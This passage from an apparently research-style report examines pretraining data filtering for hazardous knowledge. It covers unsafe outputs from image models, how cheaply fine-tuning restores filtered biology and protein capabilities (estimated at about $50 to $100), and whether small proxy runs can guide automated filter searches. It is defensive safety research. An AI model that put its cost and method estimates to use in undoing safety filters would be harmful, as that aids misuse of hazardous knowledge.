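The results for images are much less reassuring. *No Safe Dose* trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on collections that differed in size and in the share of unsafe images. It judged 10,000 pictures from each model, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to draw out unsafe content. The model whose training data contained no flagged images still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the model trained on the original collection, where 1.2% of images were unsafe. Removing every image that any of four classifiers flagged lowered the rate only to 13.6%. The paper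 attributes this to the model's ability to combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture.

With ordinary prompts, every model produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time, so a developer who tested only those prompts would have seen no difference between the filtered and unfiltered models.

The team then fine-tuned all the models on a small collection of attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe. The cleanest model's rate of unsafe images rose by 8.7 points to 25.3%, while the rates of models trained on some unsafe images rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. The clean model's four-point lead over the model trained on the original collection therefore shrank to at most 1.3 points. This probably happened because fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic pictures of all kinds, including unsafe ones.

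*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports a similar result for three-billion-parameter models fine-tuned only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. The filtered model's correlation with measurements on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one was still 0.091 behind. A developer should report both comparisons, because the gap to an equally fine-tuned unfiltered model measures what the filter still achieves, while the filtered model's own score is a better guide to what a user could do with it.

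EleutherAI's result probably differs because its test asked for specific facts, which Wikipedia text is unlikely to teach, whereas drawing and ranking mutations depend more on general skill. If so, the effect of a filter aimed at facts should survive ordinary post-training better than the effect of one aimed at a skill or a style. The only sure check is to run the developer's own post-training and then repeat the earlier tests, including those for refusals, because some kinds of filter make refusals harder to teach.

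### Attempts to restore the removed knowledge

For an open-weight model, the developer also needs to know how much additional training would restore the filtered knowledge. EleutherAI's filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, more than ten times what post-training safeguards withstood. The protein team spent $47 to $79 to restore the performance its largest filtered model had lost, and estimates that reversing EleutherAI's filter would cost less than $100.

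Both can be true, because EleutherAI compared filtering with other safeguards and the protein team compared it with an attacker's budget. Three hundred million tokens is a lot of fine-tuning, but only about 0.06% of the text EleutherAI used to train the model. By the earlier pricing rule, one such run takes about nine H100-hours, or about $50 at the $5 an hour the protein team assumed for a newer processor. EleutherAI says that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more.

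The protein team treats EleutherAI's 10,000 steps as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, but the filtered language models still scored below the unfiltered one when the run ended, so the $50 attack only partly worked. Nobody has published the cost of a full recovery. It might still be modest, since a run ten times as long would cost about $500 at the same rate.

The cost of the training text is the larger uncertainty. Protein sequences are mostly public, so the protein team reasonably left out the cost of finding them, but hazardous text is harder to gather. EleutherAI thinks a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert help, but says nobody understands well how the effort spent on such data relates to its effect. The documents a filter removes would be an obvious starting point, so EleutherAI did not release them. An attacker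 might instead use an open model trained on unfiltered data.

Averages can make a filter look more durable than it is for the worst hazards. In the 650-million-parameter protein models, restoring performance on a group of pathogens of particular concern took about a third as much compute as it did for bacterial and unclassified viruses. A developer should report the compute needed to restore performance on each hazard separately.

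Small proxy models are little help in estimating how much training a full-size model would need to recover from filtering. The protein models with 8 million and 35 million parameters had recovered by the first measurement, which gave only an upper bound on the training they needed. Proxies can still be used to compare kinds of filter. In Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many medical tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model as a model protected by RMU, a standard unlearning method. Loss masking raised this to three times and token removal to 13. Document filtering did much worse here than in EleutherAI's experiment, perhaps because EleutherAI deliberately removed far more than it needed to. Each of these models cost under $500 to train by the earlier estimate, so a developer can afford to run this comparison on a few shortlisted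 filters.

Researchers disagree about whether recovery gets easier as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning compute to recover, as a share of pretraining compute. The protein team found that this share rose with model size, and said its finding was contrary to Rathi and Radford's.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams set the length of pretraining. If pretraining took D tokens and recovery takes T, then recovery's share of the pretraining length is T/D. Rathi and Radford increased D in proportion to model size, while the protein team kept D fixed, so any increase in T raised the share in the protein experiment.

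The protein figures support this explanation. Recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations) at 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 at three billion. Each token takes 4.1 times as much compute at the larger size, so the larger model needed 0.7 to 1.4 times as many tokens, although it was 4.6 times the size. If the team had scaled pretraining with model size, the share would probably have fallen, as in Rathi and Radford's experiment. This is uncertain because the effect of filtering also grew with longer pretraining, which would have left more for fine-tuning to restore.

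An attacker pays the absolute cost, which for the protein models rose from about $1 at 150 million parameters to $47–$79 at three billion. The protein team suggests that this cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but that seems doubtful if the number of tokens needed keeps growing slowly. Under the pricing rule, fine-tuning a model with Beam's 23 billion active parameters would cost about $165 on a billion tokens and about $1,650 on ten billion, assuming the attacker already has the text.

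## Whether small experiments are fast enough to matter

A full run takes about 20,000 H100-hours, and the proxy run that Meng and colleagues used takes ten minutes on one H100. One full run uses as much compute as 120,000 proxy runs, enough to test about 30,000 candidate filters with four runs each. The chance that testing so many filters finds a better one depends on how closely the proxy's ranking matches the ranking from full runs. Whether the project finishes sooner depends on how long the developer waits for the full runs that check the winning filter.

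### What 30,000 candidates buy

Suppose every candidate filter has a true quality, meaning how well it would do in a full run. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of true quality among the candidates, and r the correlation between proxy scores and true quality. If a developer tests N candidates and picks the one with the best proxy score, its expected advantage over an average candidate is

gain = r × s × m(N)

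where m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's proxy score lies on average m(N) standard deviations above the mean. A candidate whose proxy score lies z standard deviations above the mean has an expected true quality r × s × z above the mean, which gives the formula. The table shows the gain in units of s.

| Candidates | m(N) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
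|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 30,000 | 4.11 | 1.23 | 2.47 | 3.70 |

With 10 candidates, raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 helps nearly as much as increasing the number of candidates to 1,000. Searching about 30 candidates with an r of 0.6 does as well as searching 30,000 with an r of 0.3. Suppose the filters remove 60% of a model's hazardous knowledge on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A search over 1,000 of them would find one that removes about 70% if r is 0.3, and about 79% if r is 0.6.

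The formula measures the gain over the average candidate, but a developer's existing filter is usually better than average. If it is one spread above the average, a search over 1,000 candidates with an r of 0.3 would on average return a slightly worse filter.

The formula also treats the candidates as independent draws from one normal distribution, with the same r for the best candidates as for the rest. Agents break these assumptions, which can make the formula err in either direction. An agent that tunes one idea a thousand times has tested far fewer than a thousand independent candidates, but an agent that learns from its scores raises the average quality of what it tries, which the formula ignores. The assumption about r is the most worrying, because a strong search is especially likely to find filters that score well for the wrong reasons, such as discarding exam papers.

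### Better proxies or more of them

Repeating each proxy run can raise r. If a single run has an r of 0.3 only because scores vary randomly from run to run, averaging four runs per candidate would raise r to about 0.53. Using the same compute to test four times as many candidates, 120,000 instead of 30,000, would raise m(N) by only about 8%. Repeats cannot help if the proxy ranks filters wrongly because it is too small.

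Meng and colleagues trained all four models on the same sample of 880,000 documents, so averaging their results cannot remove the variation that comes from which documents were sampled. That could matter a lot for a safety filter. If 1% of the documents were hazardous, the sample would contain 8,800 of them. A filter that misses 2% of these leaves 176 in the data, and one that misses 1% leaves 88. To tell the two filters apart, a ten-minute training run would have to be sensitive to a difference of 88 documents, so a harness should add hazardous text to the sample.

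A developer can also train larger proxies. The table uses the earlier compute estimates to show how many candidates a developer could test with 20,000 H100-hours at each of three proxy sizes. It also shows the r that each proxy would need to match the ten-minute loop if that loop had an r of 0.3.

| Proxy | H100-hours per candidate | Candidates | m(N) | r needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, four short runs | 0.67 | 30,000 | 4.11 | 0.30 |
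| 521 million parameters, one run | 22 | 900 | 3.21 | 0.38 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, one run | 270 | 74 | 2.40 | 0.51 |

A 521-million-parameter proxy takes 33 times as much compute per candidate, but it is still the better choice if its r is slightly higher. Rathi and Radford could compare filters by loss at that size, so it is probably the better proxy for research on filtering hazardous knowledge.

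The count of 30,000 also leaves out the compute needed to apply each filter. Meng and colleagues' agent chose documents from an existing table of properties, but a new classifier has to score the documents first. At the speed of EleutherAI's filtering run, scoring 880,000 documents would take about six H100-hours, nine times as much as the four proxy runs. The budget would then cover about 2,900 candidates, which lowers the gain from the search by only 14%.

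### Estimates of r

Published estimates of r come from research on data quality, and some are given as the share of pairs that the small models ranked correctly. For normally distributed scores, that share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so an r of 0.3 means the small models rank about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and an r of 0.6 means about 70%.

The broadest test is *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters, on 25 corpora. Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of pairs of corpora as the billion-parameter models did, which corresponds to an r of about 0.81. Predictability varied greatly by benchmark. Scoring small models by the probability they gave to correct answers predicted the better of two corpora more than 80% of the time on several standard benchmarks, with 0.01%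 of the target's compute. Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed close to unpredictable without data from the target runs themselves.

In the Olmix experiments on data mixtures, Chen and colleagues measured rank correlations above 0.89 for proxy models with at least 15 million parameters, and a correlation of 0.73 for proxy models with one million.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for hazardous knowledge. Across ten training sets, the losses of 57-million-parameter models correlated highly with those of 760-million-parameter models that took 175 times as much compute. On two tests the correlation held even though the small models answered no better than chance, so loss may still rank training sets correctly when accuracy is too low to do so. Small models trained with 370 times less compute than the large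 ones were worse predictors on two of the six tests.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, are more pessimistic about the way small proxy models are ordinarily used. They argue that researchers should compare corpora after tuning the large model's training settings for each one, as a company would. In that comparison, across 23 data recipes, proxies with the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) had a rank correlation below 0.75 with the tuned models. For many individual subjects the correlation was near zero or negative. This is a bad sign for filtering, because forget loss is measured on one subject.

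To fix this, they cut the proxy's learning rate by a factor of 10 to 100, which raised the correlation on overall loss above 0.92. Their explanation is that with tiny steps the result depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles the test text, while larger steps add effects that depend on the training settings. This fix takes no extra compute, but it may not suit safety filters. A proxy that barely learns would mostly measure how much text resembling the forget domain is left, and a classifier can estimate that without training a proxy.

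A different measurement could also raise r. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran small models on expert-written solutions and recorded how often each model's top guess was the expert's next word, how uncertain the model was, and similar statistics. On Magnusson and colleagues' 25 corpora, the best of these measures ranked the corpora as well as testing the small models directly did, with about 1/10,000 of the compute. In a separate test on 18 finished models, a combination of the measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on hard reasoning tests, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. A filter researcher could try this with expert answers to medical questions, which are closer to what a misuser wants than the average sentence of a medical paper.

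All these estimates probably overstate r for a search among similar filters. Let e be the typical error of the proxy, in the same units as true quality. Then

r = s / √(s² + e²)

If r is 0.8 for a varied set of corpora, the error e is 0.75 times their spread. For filters with a quarter of that spread and the same error, r falls to about 0.32. Magnusson and colleagues compared corpora from quite different sources, whereas an agent adjusting a blocklist compares nearly identical corpora. The large models in these four comparisons of training data also had at most about one billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published an r for safety filters. The test on ten medical filters proposed earlier would measure it for about $5,100.

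### Waiting for the full runs

Suppose a developer searches for a filter, then trains three full-size models, two on data filtered by the two best candidates and one on unfiltered data, which takes 60,000 H100-hours. An agent doing the search tests 1,000 candidates in batches of up to 64, while a person tests 50 and needs half an hour of work for each.

| Processors | Agent tests 1,000 candidates | Person tests 50 candidates | Three full runs |
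|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 days | 3 working days | 10 months |
| 256 | 3 hours | 3 working days | 10 days |
| 5,000 | 3 hours | 3 working days | 12 hours |

With 256 processors, the number Tice and colleagues had, the person's project takes about 13 days and the agent's takes about 10. Even an agent that worked instantly could make the project at most 1.3 times faster. The agent's main advantage is that it tests more candidates, which makes the gain 44% larger at the same r. On an eight-processor machine, the search hardly changes how long the project takes.

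Labour takes up most of a project's calendar time only for developers with thousands of processors, so automation speeds up research most for the organisations that already have the most compute. Geodesic Research has access to a British cluster of about 5,000 comparable processors, which it shares with other groups. If it could use them all, automating the search would cut the project from three and a half days to less than one.

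If both finalists fail the hidden tests, training two more takes another six and a half days on 256 processors, however fast the search was. A higher r reduces the number of such rounds, so it saves time as well as improving the filter. Testing in stages is one way to raise r. After 1,000 ten-minute proxy runs, the developer could train 521-million-parameter models with the best 30 filters, then 1.8-billion-parameter models with the best five. The whole sequence would take about 2,700 H100-hours, or 13% of the compute for one full run.

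Experiments on text that a developer adds may largely avoid the slow step, which is full pretraining. Geodesic Research is moving away from full pretraining runs because it found midtraining sufficient. Starting from published base models also lets it work with much more capable models, mostly one with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. AI companies told the group that they can adopt midtraining changes more easily than pretraining changes. This shortcut doesn't work for filters that remove text, because a test late in training gives little evidence about the effects of removal.

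### What researchers say about labour

Classifier work involves little waiting, so a person's time limits how fast it goes. This is the clearest case for automation, and it doesn't depend on r until the developer has to choose between finished filters.

O'Brien's group runs unusually large experiments for a non-profit. He and his colleagues spend about an hour writing a very detailed plan for Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models, and set up many custom checks on its work. He reports a significant gain so far without obvious harm to his own thinking, but adds that this may be because long training runs leave his team some downtime. He sometimes deliberately underuses his agents so he can concentrate on a single task. This is one researcher's unmeasured impression, but it suggests that agents help even when training runs limit the pace of research.

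His account also supports the opposite view. He says the group used simple models in its AI-text experiment because it was pretraining from scratch on a limited compute budget, which an agent could not have increased.

O'Brien has begun to run into Fable's guardrails on AI research and development. They have not interfered with launching or monitoring training runs, but they flag ambitious infrastructure work, especially analysis of detailed records of what the processors are doing. He doesn't yet know how much he loses by falling back on Opus, a less capable Claude model, but he calls this the first case where such guardrails might materially affect his safety research. He said that, with limited time, accepting Claude's safeguards was less trouble than switching to open models.

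The effect could be substantial, because faster code shortens the full runs, which take up most of the time. Geodesic's processors ran slower than EleutherAI's, and closing that gap would save about a fifth of a full run, or nearly 4,000 H100-hours, enough to test about 6,000 candidates in the ten-minute loop. Anthropic has an obvious reason for the restriction, since the same optimisation would speed up training for any model.

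### Compute as the bottleneck, and the comparison with capability research

Economists have the same disagreement about AI research as a whole. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace compute. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so more labour could make up for scarce compute. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution near zero, so more labour alone achieves almost nothing. The paper notes that its data on compute and wages are limited.

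Careful thought seems to reduce the computation needed for some parts of filter research but not others. In classifier work, a clever choice of training examples can save a lot of computation. Confirming a filter at full size still requires the full-size run, however carefully researchers plan it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) also treat experimental compute as a possible bottleneck. They estimate that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point rise on an index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain per point at roughly 9% since coding agents launched, though they think it has been rising. They also count the split of AI companies' research spending between people, data and compute among the biggest unknowns. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a large developer's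 filtering team is short of compute or staff.

Capability research benefits more from the same tools. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent run 700 experiments on a small language model in two days, about one every four minutes. The agent found 20 changes that shortened training, and together they made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Training speed suits this kind of automated search well because it can be measured even on a tiny model.

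In capability work, the evidence that small models reliably predict how large ones behave is sometimes weaker than it looks. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a seven-billion-parameter one. It compared only five training settings, so a correlation of 0.90 means the two models ranked them identically except for one neighbouring pair that was swapped. A random ordering would match at least that well about 4% of the time (5 of 120 possible orderings). The paper also found that high learning rates that looked promising on the small model could cause overfitting on the large one.

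Even so, a capability search with an r of 0.8 gains about 2.7 times as much from 1,000 candidates, relative to their spread, as a filter search with an r of 0.3. A developer that gives both teams the same agents should expect capabilities to improve faster, unless filters have more room for improvement. Filters may well have more room, since Meng and colleagues' agents barely beat random selection, while Rathi and Radford greatly reduced their models' medical knowledge by switching from document to token filtering.

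Large differences like that one are also likely to have the highest r. At the same r, ten candidates give nearly half the gain of 1,000, and both r and the spread s should be larger if the ten are different kinds of filter rather than ten settings of one. If r were 0.8 for ten such filters and 0.32 for 1,000 variations with a quarter of the spread, the ten would gain nearly five times as much. A person can set up ten experiments in a week, so an agent's speed would matter less than whether it tried all ten kinds.
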